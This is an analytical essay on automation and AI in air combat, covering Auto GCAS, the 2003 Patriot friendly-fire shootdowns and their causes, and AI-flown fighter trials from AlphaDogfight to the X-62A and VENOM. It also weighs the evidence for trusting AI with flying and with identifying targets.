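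The consequences of errors also differ. A pilot usually loses only a few seconds and perhaps a target to a needless pull-up, which is far less serious than a mistaken missile shot. When Auto GCAS lacks good data, it can go into standby and leave the pilot no worse off than in an older F-16. Software that has taken over part of a battle may have no safe default, because doing nothing can also get people killed.

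Success would also be harder to recognise. Investigators can reconstruct a dive and calculate whether the aircraft would have hit the ground, but if a pilot survives after following a recommendation to turn north, nobody can calculate with similar confidence what would have happened on a southerly course.

The system's design may transfer to other uses more readily than its record. Hobbs and Li point out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. It is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple, inspectable monitor checks a more complicated controller and intervenes when that controller is about to break a safety limit. In the F-16 the controller is a human pilot, but it could be a neural network. Such a monitor could keep an AI-flown fighter from hitting the ground because engineers can state that limit exactly, but they have no equally exact rule for telling a hostile aircraft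 from a friendly one.

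## Patriot missile batteries and the friendly aircraft they shot down in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, soldiers operating the US Army's Patriot air defence system had to distinguish enemy missiles from friendly aircraft, sometimes within a minute. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, and a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. Patriot did well at its main job of missile defence, however. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

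### What the software decided and what it left to the crew

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where soldiers watch the radar's tracks. Software uses each track's flight path and other characteristics to classify the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. One important clue is whether the object answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted reply, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4.

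*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is level 6. Automatic mode gave the crew few points at which they could influence an engagement.

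Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and busier airspace, where mistaken identity is much more likely. The Army fielded it in 1984 with official guidance not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to carry out each step of an engagement. Units used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and according to Hawley, the Army came out of the war too confident in it.

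### Three incidents in eleven days

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. The pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, received no reply and fired in self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

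The crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, puts the time from classification to impact at three minutes. The British board listed contributing factors on both sides.

| Factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning |
| The battery's IFF | It had no Mode 1 codes loaded |
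| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, so a descending Tornado fitted them |
| Links to other units | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Training and firing doctrine | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
| Rules of engagement | They did not stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft |
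| Routes and instructions | Planners had not allowed for Patriot positions, and guidance on flying without IFF was misleading |

The battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Cove notes that the other Tornado's IFF was working, so a crew with the full air picture might have noticed that the supposed missile was flying with a friendly aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) relayed an early report that the downed Tornado had missed its cleared return zone, but the board found that it had followed the published speed and height procedures.

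On 24 March, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the pilot's side believed the battery was hostile. Pilots had reason to be nervous, since Patriot radars often locked on to friendly aircraft.

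After the Tornado's loss, some units left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby because commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying south after bombing Baghdad. According to CNA (2018), a US research organisation, an E-3 radar aircraft was tracking them as friendly, but Patriot listed them as unknown and the two sets of tracks were never matched.

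The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the military's summary of the shootdown. One battery mistook an F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery also identified the aircraft as a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the other crews more confident. The command centre gave an order, and two missiles destroyed the aircraft, killing Lieutenant Nathan White.

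According to Hawley, the officer ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired by itself. The officer either did not know this or forgot it. The standby arrangement therefore gave people a veto that one of them could give up by accident. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado apparently chose to fire deliberately, but based that decision on the software's wrong classification.

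### Hawley's explanation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's air defence chief, asked how crews could be vigilant after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent that summer and autumn looking for an answer. Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) sets out the team's two main findings.

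The team called the first problem "undisciplined automation". Designers had automated every function they could and left operators to monitor the result, much as Bainbridge had described in process plants. The second problem was automation bias among the crews, who had in effect handed control to the machine. The team avoided blaming the crews too heavily, because they had done what the Army trained them to do.

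Training was short and relied on rote drills. After 1991, the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience level, and routine postings moved soldiers on before they became expert. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

Hawley warned of this in a 1992 paper, and says a member of the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. The Army Research Laboratory did not publish a version of it until 2005, and Hawley has an interest in being right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army trained crews to trust the system, and the Army's own inquiry criticised the rote drills.

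### Equipment faults and broken procedures

The US military put more weight on equipment in explaining the Tornado's loss. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's IFF and found no negligence by the crew. The Defense Science Board said Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly" in the war and in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

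False tracks were a separate fault. Riggs (2004), a television journalist who travelled with a Patriot unit, describes in *Blue On Blue* how missiles appeared on screens when none existed. A battery in Jordan had seen the same problem before the invasion, but units in Kuwait did not hear about it. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software and military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could create these false tracks when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft.

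Accounts disagree about why the Patriot system engaged the F/A-18. CNA says that the software misclassified the aircraft. According to Hawley's 2017 account, radar interference created a false missile track, and the interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for the missile. The difference affects whether the crew could have caught the error by checking the track's speed. A ballistic missile at three times the speed of sound travels roughly a kilometre a second, about four times as fast as a jet airliner or a cruising fighter. If the track was the aircraft, its speed should have revealed the error, but a false track might have shown a missile's speed.

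Riggs's sources say the battery could have retrieved this information, but the missiles launched before anyone checked it. Investigators cannot use recordings to settle the question because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

Others blame procedure. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a finding that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, though the published summary gave no details. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, said that crews who could not tell missiles from aircraft needed much more restrictive rules of engagement.

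*Machine Failing* traces the problem further back, to an acquisition process that sought soldiers' views only when the design was almost finished. It says more experienced operators probably would not have made much difference, because they would still have had little time or information for overruling the software.

Two episodes in Riggs's report suggest that crews could sometimes question the display and hold fire. On the night White died, the crew of a battery about 100 miles farther south saw the other F/A-18 turn into a missile on their screen. Despite an order to launch, the officers examined the flight data first and held fire. The next day, the crew of the battery involved in White's death saw fifteen ballistic missiles at once while out of contact with the command centre. They had authority to shoot, but the officers did not trust the display and did nothing. Riggs relies on unnamed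 Army sources, so this is weaker evidence than an official finding. If it is accurate, the first crew had more time and the second had a recent reason for doubt. Neither had received more training, which supports Hawley's argument about misplaced trust more than his argument that crews need years of expertise.

Hawley's explanation seems incomplete for the Tornado. The British board concluded that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, and tighter classification criteria might also have done so, even with the same crew. But the board also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew saw a false missile because of the equipment, but their training helps to explain why they did not wait. Hawley's account is stronger for the F/A-18, where an officer fired the weapon apparently without meaning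 to.

Friendly fire would still have been a danger without the automation. CNA describes two American A-10 pilots who attacked British vehicles near Basra on 28 March 2003, killing one soldier. They had seen orange panels that marked the vehicles as friendly and asked their controller about them. He said no friendly forces were near, and the pilots decided the panels were rockets. CNA argues that people should exercise control throughout the targeting process, not only when someone pulls the trigger. For Patriot, that would have included loading the Mode 1 codes, narrowing the criteria to weapons Iraq might use, and routing aircraft away from the batteries.

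### Why most alarms can be false

The Defense Science Board compared the nine ballistic missile engagements with about 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Enemy objects were therefore far rarer than in the earlier identification example, where one contact in 100 was hostile and only about one in six contacts flagged as hostile actually was.

Suppose that more accurate software correctly labels 99% of enemy missiles and mislabels only one friendly sortie in 1,000. These rates are illustrative and are not Patriot's real ones. The share of missile alarms that are right is

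true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms) = (9 × 0.99) / (9 × 0.99 + 41,000 × 0.001) = 8.9 / 49.9, or about 18%.

More than four in five alarms would be false, even though the software classifies 99.9% of objects correctly. The share of false alarms depends heavily on what is in the sky.

| Situation | Missiles | Friendly sorties | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
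| Proportions of 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | 8.9 | 41 | 18% |
| Same, with a tenth of the errors on friendly aircraft | 9 | 41,000 | 8.9 | 4.1 | 68% |
| Heavy missile attack | 900 | 1,000 | 891 | 1 | 99.9% |
| No enemy missiles of the type | 0 | 41,000 | 0 | 41 | 0% |

Trusting the software would make sense in the heavy attack, the kind of war that automatic mode suited. The last row is closer to the Tornado's case. If an enemy fires no anti-radiation missiles, every alarm for one is false, however good the software is.

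The calculation also treats each sortie as one chance of error, but several of the roughly 60 Patriot batteries might track the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations in the millions. At one error per 100,000 observations, a million observations would still produce ten false alarms.

As with the two human checkers earlier, a second battery's agreement helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If its errors were independent, it would confirm about 0.04 false alarms out of 41, and about 99.5% of the confirmed alarms would be right. If it repeated one in ten of the first battery's errors, that share would fall to 68%. If it repeated them all, its agreement would add almost no evidence. The batteries that misidentified the F/A-18 were tracking the same aircraft with the same kind of radar and software, so their operators had less reason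 for confidence than two matching reports suggested.

A crew may be justified in firing on an alarm that is probably false. The battery near Karbala expected chemical warheads. Under the earlier rule for comparing the two kinds of mistake, an alarm that was right 18% of the time could have justified a launch there if missing a missile was at least five times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, and if the only alternative was to ignore the alarm. An anti-radiation missile mainly threatens the radar and the soldiers near it. If that harm is about equal to the loss of a friendly aircraft, the alarm must be more likely right than wrong to justify firing. In both cases, a check that takes a few seconds is worthwhile if the crew has time.

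Patriot's wartime rate of friendly fire depends heavily on the denominator. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one per 20,000, but those two shootdowns made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200, crews or the system's other safeguards prevented an engagement in 99% of those cases. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that crews trusted every symbol they saw, though many of the false tracks may have looked implausible or posed no threat.

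### What the Army and the RAF changed

The quickest change came after the F/A-18's loss, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. They did not fire again during the invasion, so the absence of further shootdowns does not show whether crews had become better at identification. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, and that Iraq happened to fire no more of them. The Air Force still held this authority when he wrote in 2017.

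The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to explicitly approve each engagement. It has the same effect as putting launchers on standby, but without the risk that readying them will trigger an automatic launch. The Army also increased oversight of firing decisions and began using incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the system's classifications.

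Training reform went less far. Hawley's team built a demonstration course around difficult cases and expert coaching, and tried it with soldiers from an operational unit. The results were good, and units became able to buy extra training equipment, but the Army did not adopt the teaching method the team considered most important. By 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and soldiers still changed jobs before becoming proficient.

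The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its IFF after take-off with an actual query and reply. He also recommended that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. Both changes are inexpensive and do not depend on anyone's judgement in the final minute, and the second addresses the fault that the Tornado's crew could not see.

There is little evidence that the American changes worked. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests of later Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. The Pentagon's director of testing, Michael Gilmore, found that one upgrade required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

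Tests need to reflect how rare enemy missiles are. In 2005 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, called for simulations with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. At the illustrative error rate of one in 1,000, a trial with ten friendly aircraft would have about a 1% chance of revealing a false alarm. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 3,000 friendly tracks without an error to show that the true rate was no higher than one in 1,000. Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026) links the friendly-fire losses over Kuwait in 2026 to the same recurring pattern, but the forces and conditions were different, so such cases are a poor measure of whether the Patriot reforms worked.

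## Fighters flown by AI, from AlphaDogfight to the VENOM F-16s

In most experiments in which AI flies a fighter, the organisers decide beforehand who the enemy is, so the software only has to outfly it, whereas Patriot's software had to identify the objects on its radar. The best known of these experiments is the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA held between late 2019 and August 2020. In the final event, an AI agent (here, a program that flies the aircraft by itself) beat an experienced US Air Force pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights between two F-16s. A dogfight is a fight within visual range in which each pilot tries to get behind the other, or at least to aim a weapon at the other aircraft.

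DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). The contest was a precursor to a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which aimed to increase pilots' trust in combat automation. Eight companies took part, one with only four people, and each had less than a year to develop its agent, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

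The agents improved quickly. They struggled to fly at the first trial, but by January 2020 pilots thought their flying resembled real fighter manoeuvres. The winning agent, Falco, came from Heron Systems, a small company. Falco made 213 kills against the other companies' agents and lost 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The human pilot who fought it, known only by the call sign "Banger", never fired a shot at it.

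### What favoured the software

Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that Falco received exact data on the position and movement of both aircraft, which no real fighter has about its opponent. The only weapon was a gun, and nobody had to decide when to fire it. An aircraft did damage whenever it held its opponent within about one degree of its nose, at a range of up to 3,000 feet. This zone is a cone about 105 feet across at 3,000 feet but only 35 feet across at 1,000 feet, roughly the wingspan of an F-16, so precise pointing mattered a great deal.

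The simulation also left out the peacetime training rules that require US pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid nearly head-on gun shots. Both aircraft routinely broke these limits. The rules would not apply in a war, but Banger argued that years of obeying them build habits, and that Falco exploited a human pilot's reluctance to fly so close. If so, part of the score reflects training habits rather than a limit on human ability.

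Some conditions helped the human. Banger sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset, so hard turns were not exhausting as they would have been in a real F-16. The organisers did not let the agents learn during the event, but Banger changed tactics between rounds. In the fifth round Banger took the fight down to the minimum altitude, because Heron's earlier agents had often flown below it when defending. Heron had fixed the fault by then, and Falco won again.

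If Falco and the pilot had been equally matched, Falco would have won all five fights only about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But at 95% confidence, the result is compatible with a true winning rate as low as 55% against this pilot, and it doesn't show how Falco would perform against others. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, told The Next Web (2020) that Falco might have been exploiting some artefact of the simulator. "Modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed," he said. More simulated fights could have narrowed the range of plausible winning rates, but only real flights could show whether Falco's success depended on the simulator.

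### How reinforcement learning produces a pilot

The agents built by Heron and the runner-up, Lockheed Martin, learned their tactics through training, whereas the builders of Pilot's Associate wrote tactics into their system. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) explains how Lockheed's agent learned. The agent read the state of both aircraft and set the throttle and the three main control surfaces fifty times per simulated second. The simulator returned a reward, and over many fights, training adjusted a neural network to choose actions that led to higher total reward.

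The method looked for the way of flying that maximised the expected value of

Σ (r + αH),

where the sum runs over every step of the fight, r is the reward at that step, H measures how varied the agent's choices are, and α sets how much variety counts. Without the second term, an agent might settle on the first tactic that worked and never discover a better one.

The contest rewarded only damage. At a distance of d feet, an aircraft holding its opponent in the cone did (3,000 − d) / 2,500 units of damage a second, as long as d was at least 500. It did damage four times as fast at 1,000 feet as at 2,500. An untrained agent almost never gets its opponent into the cone, so it would receive almost no reward to learn from. Lockheed's engineers, with advice from fighter pilots, added smaller rewards for steps such as pointing towards the opponent or closing in from behind.

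They also added penalties. The rules counted an aircraft as lost if it went below 1,000 feet. With h as the height in feet, the penalty at each step was

−4 / (1 + e^((h − 1,300)/20)).

The penalty is almost zero at 1,400 feet, 2 points at 1,300 and nearly the full 4 points at 1,000, so the agent learned to keep a margin. But a penalty only discourages low flight, and an agent may still fly low if the reward is large enough or if training did not cover the situation. At an earlier stage, Heron's agents went below the limit in almost half of their defensive situations. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance, by contrast, takes control regardless of what the pilot is trying to do.

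Lockheed trained three neural networks to fly in different ways and a fourth to choose among them ten times a second. The first manoeuvred for a position behind the opponent from which it could not be dislodged. The other two manoeuvred for shots, and one of them made closer, more damaging attacks that left it more exposed. Both were rewarded equally for pointing at the opponent from any side, so they learned to attack head-on. Each of the three flying networks took up to a month to train, and the fourth took up to a week.

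The training opponents mattered as much as the rewards. Lockheed's agent trained first against easy scripted opponents, then against earlier versions of itself and imitations of its rivals, about thirty in all. Heron used a league of 102 agents with different rewards and designs, and trained Falco for about five weeks on at least four billion examples. Varied opponents prepare an agent for more tactics, but only for those that a person or another agent has already produced in the same simulator.

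Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. Because two agents of different design beat expert pilots, it is less likely that Falco's win was peculiar to Heron's software. But both agents used the same simulator, so the second result does not remove Javorsek's doubt.

Lockheed found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced slightly different outputs on different graphics processors, which is a problem for anyone who has to certify such software. The differences were around one part in a million, and Pope and colleagues suspect rounding caused them. Compounded fifty times a second, they were sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The team reduced the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places, but a test on one computer may still be a poor guide to how the same agent will perform on another, particularly in a close fight.

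### From the simulator to the X-62A

For real flights, ACE used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 whose flight controls can imitate those of other aircraft. AI agents could send it commands much as they had to a simulated aircraft, while separate software enforced limits. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that AI first flew it in early December 2022, at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

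DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the team made 21 test flights by September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes three periods of testing with almost daily reprogramming. That is a good way to improve software quickly, but it means the flights tested a changing system. Even if all 21 had tested the same system without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one flight in seven under the 3/n rule.

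In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights. The AI broke none of the training rules that both sides had ignored in AlphaDogfight, probably the clearest advance over the 2020 contest.

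The safety pilots could not have reacted fast enough to be the main protection in those passes. If the closing speed was 1,200 miles an hour, the aircraft would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, less time than pilots took to begin moving the controls in the tests that Fitts and colleagues cited. The X-62A therefore also had automatic "safety trips", fixed rules that kept it within set flight limits and away from the ground and other aircraft, while the safety pilots watched over the flight as a whole.

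That arrangement made the tests possible but did not provide a way to approve learned software for normal service. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems. The safety trips could enforce a minimum height but not guarantee that the AI's tactics were sensible.

### Who won the real dogfights

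Officials have not published the AI's win/loss ratio, citing "national security" to Breaking Defense. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, told Defense One (2024) that asking who won did not capture the purpose of the tests, which was to show that AI agents could fly safely in air combat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* adds that there were several engagements. Hefron's answer is reasonable for a safety programme, but without published results, the 2023 flights cannot support a claim that AI beats human pilots in real aircraft.

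The most specific public account is of a later flight, on 2 May 2024, when Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A while it manoeuvred against a crewed F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In F-16 Dogfight, AI and Human Pilots Are ‘Roughly an Even Fight’* reports that Kendall tried three versions of the AI in about 10 to 12 situations, with simulated missiles and guns. The opposing pilot had 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience. Kendall called the contest "roughly an even fight" and thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot. According to Fox News, people flew the take-off and landing, while the AI made the tactical decisions in between.

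Twelve fights are too few to rank anyone. If the AI had won six of them, its true winning rate could be from about 21% to 79%, at 95% confidence. Each version would have had only about four attempts.

Fortune (2024) carried a report that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots, after about two dozen flights like the first dogfight. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, told The War Zone that the company's fighter agent won 99.9% of its engagements. That figure can't be compared with Kendall's even fight without knowing who the opponents were and whether the fights were simulated. The evidence suggests that by 2024 AI could compete with experienced pilots at close range in real aircraft, but not that it had repeated its clean sweep of 2020.

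### Standard F-16s, live sensors and longer ranges

There is only one X-62A, which limits how much testing it can do. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown an F-16 from the VENOM programme at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. VENOM fits ordinary F-16s with a kit that connects AI to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit and switches between human and AI control with one switch. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026) reports a fleet of six aircraft and says that leaving the core avionics unchanged keeps certification short.

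The flights came two years after the modifications began (D'Urso, 2026, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*). DARPA announced no combat results, so the flights matter for the amount of testing they make possible. Six aircraft can fly the same situation many times with the same software version, which the early X-62A flights rarely did. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reports a plan to expand from single aircraft to several over the next 12 to 24 months.

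Tests on the X-62A have begun to address one of the main criticisms of AlphaDogfight, that its agents had perfect information. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the aircraft's AI completed 27 intercepts of a T-38 trainer in eight flights in April 2026. The AI steered by live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied more on simulated target information. Infrared sensors generally measure direction much better than distance, so this was a more realistic problem than the one Falco solved. A parallel programme tested rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators.

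By September 2026 AI was routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, and Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* names combat beyond visual range as the next step. DARPA is pursuing this through its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, using the VENOM aircraft. At these ranges the pilot knows the opponent only as a track on a display, which may be wrong, late or the product of deception. Several aircraft on each side may also be sharing data.

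Learning is also harder. In a gun fight, an agent gets feedback on a small correction within a fraction of a second. A missile that covers 40 kilometres at one kilometre a second takes 40 seconds to arrive, and in that time an agent acting ten times a second makes 400 more decisions. Training has to establish which of them affected the result.

The Swedish manufacturer Saab has already flown its own agents in a Gripen E fighter at these ranges, according to Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, a November 2026 report. Saab trained the agents over millions of simulated flight hours and says real flight has now validated their ability in combat beyond visual range. But it did not announce the number of flights, details of the opponent or any results. The trial shows that a company can run such agents in a fighter built for service, but not how well they fight.

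| Test | What flew | What was simulated or unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Nothing | Both aircraft, all data and the guns |
| X-62A dogfights, 2023–24 | The AI's aircraft and a crewed F-16 | Weapons simulated; no official score |
| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | The AI's aircraft, its infrared sensor and a T-38 target | No comparison with a human pilot |
| VENOM, announced July 2026 | A modified standard F-16 with a pilot on board | No combat results |
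| Gripen E, November 2026 | A Gripen E in long-range combat scenarios | Opponent, number of flights and results unpublished |

None of these aircraft fired a real weapon at an opponent, but a test of manoeuvring does not require it. A more serious limitation is that the opponent's identity was never in doubt. When a T-38 takes off as the agreed target, there is no risk of mistaking an airliner for an enemy aircraft.

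### Measuring whether pilots trust it

ACE aimed to build pilots' trust in the AI as well as to win fights, because a pilot who constantly watches the AI gains little from it. What pilots say about how much they trust a system may not match what they do, so the programme also looked for physical and behavioural signs of trust.

*Automating Flight Control* describes flights at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory in which sensors in the cockpit of an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer, recorded the pilots' physiological responses. The company SoarTech combined such data with the pilots' use of the system to model their trust, according to Halldale Group's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. The next step was to compare that trust with the AI's ability and correct any mismatch. This is the right aim, because trusting a poor agent is more dangerous for a pilot than distrusting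 a good one. However, physiological signals are as ambiguous for trust as they are for workload.

In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell had pilots ride through live combat manoeuvres under simulated AI control while doing other tasks related to the fight. They measured the pilots' gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust in the system, with and without an aid that guided the pilots' attention. With the aid, task performance and trust rose and workload fell.

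The comparison is useful because it held the general situation constant and measured the work a pilot would do while AI flies. However, it tested the attention aid rather than the AI, whose control was only simulated, so it cannot show whether the higher trust was deserved. The same increase in trust would be harmful if the AI were unreliable.

A Canadian study followed trust over a much longer period, in a light two-seater that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023. Two test pilots and three engineers looked back at cockpit videos and flight data and rated their own trust on a scale from 0 to 1. They also estimated how much trust they had needed at the time to leave the software in control. When this threshold rose above their trust, they took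 over.

| Phase | What the crews reported or did |
|---|---|
| Taxiing | Needed little trust, but sometimes took over because the software drove too gently |
| Take-off | Needed more as speed rose; the pilot's hand hovered over the disconnect switch |
| Cruise | Trust grew slowly as the software flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot |
| Landing | Needed the most trust of any phase |

A sudden nose-down movement just after take-off reduced the pilots' trust in the software even when the movement was safe. When a test called for rapid, repeated control movements, the pilots accepted larger ones from themselves than from the software, although they knew the software had finer control. Air combat consists largely of sudden movements, so pilots may distrust an effective combat agent because of how it manoeuvres.

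These findings are suggestive at most. Five people rated flights they had conducted themselves, some long afterwards, and five of the paper's seven authors worked for the company developing the software. The trust ratings also cannot explain why participants disconnected the autopilot, because participants based those ratings partly on when they had disconnected it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred trust after the fact, and they call for controlled tests with repeatable manoeuvres.

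A better measure would record whether each takeover was necessary. Suppose the AI makes 20 serious mistakes in 1,000 manoeuvres and two pilots each take over 50 times. One catches 15 of the mistakes and the other catches 5. Both rely on the AI equally often, but the first pilot's trust is much better calibrated. Kendall has proposed a similar approach, using intensive simulation to check which of an operator's interventions were needed.

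### Kendall's argument and the problem of identification

Kendall's phrase "let the AI do it" covered decisions to kill as well as flying. He was speaking in July 2026 about the point at which AI does "a better job of deciding who to kill than the person", and he added that one had to be confident of that (Military Times, 2026). The argument is that people make mistakes, especially when they are frightened or tired, and software is neither. On this view, once tests show that software makes the decision better than a person, keeping the person in charge leads to avoidable deaths.

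Kendall set demanding conditions for handing the decision to software, and he was far from proposing to do it now. The software should be better than people at their best, not just better than a tired crew. The service must verify that it does exactly what its designers meant, under specific rules, and operators need plenty of practice with it. Kendall had also said in 2024 that the people who create, test and use such machines remain responsible under the law of war.

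One of Kendall's examples was the X-62A flight. When the fight reached its 10,000-foot floor, the AI climbed back above it and resumed the manoeuvre. Kendall concluded that the AI was "already as good as our best pilots" at this task. This claim is stronger than the "roughly even" verdict of 2024, and a few engagements with one experienced pilot do not establish it. But the evidence does support the narrower claim that software can fly a close fight about as well as a good pilot, and that evidence has probably strengthened since.

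Kendall also gave the example of a rifle range where soldiers decide whether to shoot at pop-up targets, and found it easy to imagine AI being perfect at that. It probably could be, but the range's builders decided in advance which targets were hostile, so there is always a correct answer for the software to learn. In 2020 Tim Grayson of DARPA made a similar distinction when he called dogfighting "a closed-world problem", in contrast to battle management and intuitive decisions, which he thought were still a long way off for machines. Six years of progress have made that forecast doubtful, though the distinction between the two kinds of problem has held up better.

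Three weeks before Kendall spoke, serving commanders had expressed a different view, summarized in the headline of Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026). Three objections support their view, some stronger than others.

The most serious gap is identification. All the published dogfights began after someone had decided that the other aircraft was the enemy, so they provide no evidence about making that decision. The Patriot batteries that hit the Tornado and the F/A-18 had misidentified them, and greater skill in the engagement would only have made that error deadlier. An AI may still prove better than people at identification, as Kendall expects, but a separate test would be needed to show it.

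Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties. By the 3/n rule, an AI would need about 61,500 friendly sorties without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its error rate was lower. Test aircraft will not fly that many, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation, where the result depends on whether the designers included cases such as a silent airliner or a friendly jet with a broken IFF.

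The rules of engagement are a weaker objection, at least when they are exact. Software can keep to a fixed altitude limit or stay out of a closed area more consistently than a pilot under stress, and the X-62A kept to its training rules. ACE also tested, in simulated two-against-one fights, whether agents held fire when a friendly aircraft was in the way. Rules that call for interpretation, such as those that depend on "hostile intent", are harder for software to follow because nobody can reduce them to a measurement such as a distance.

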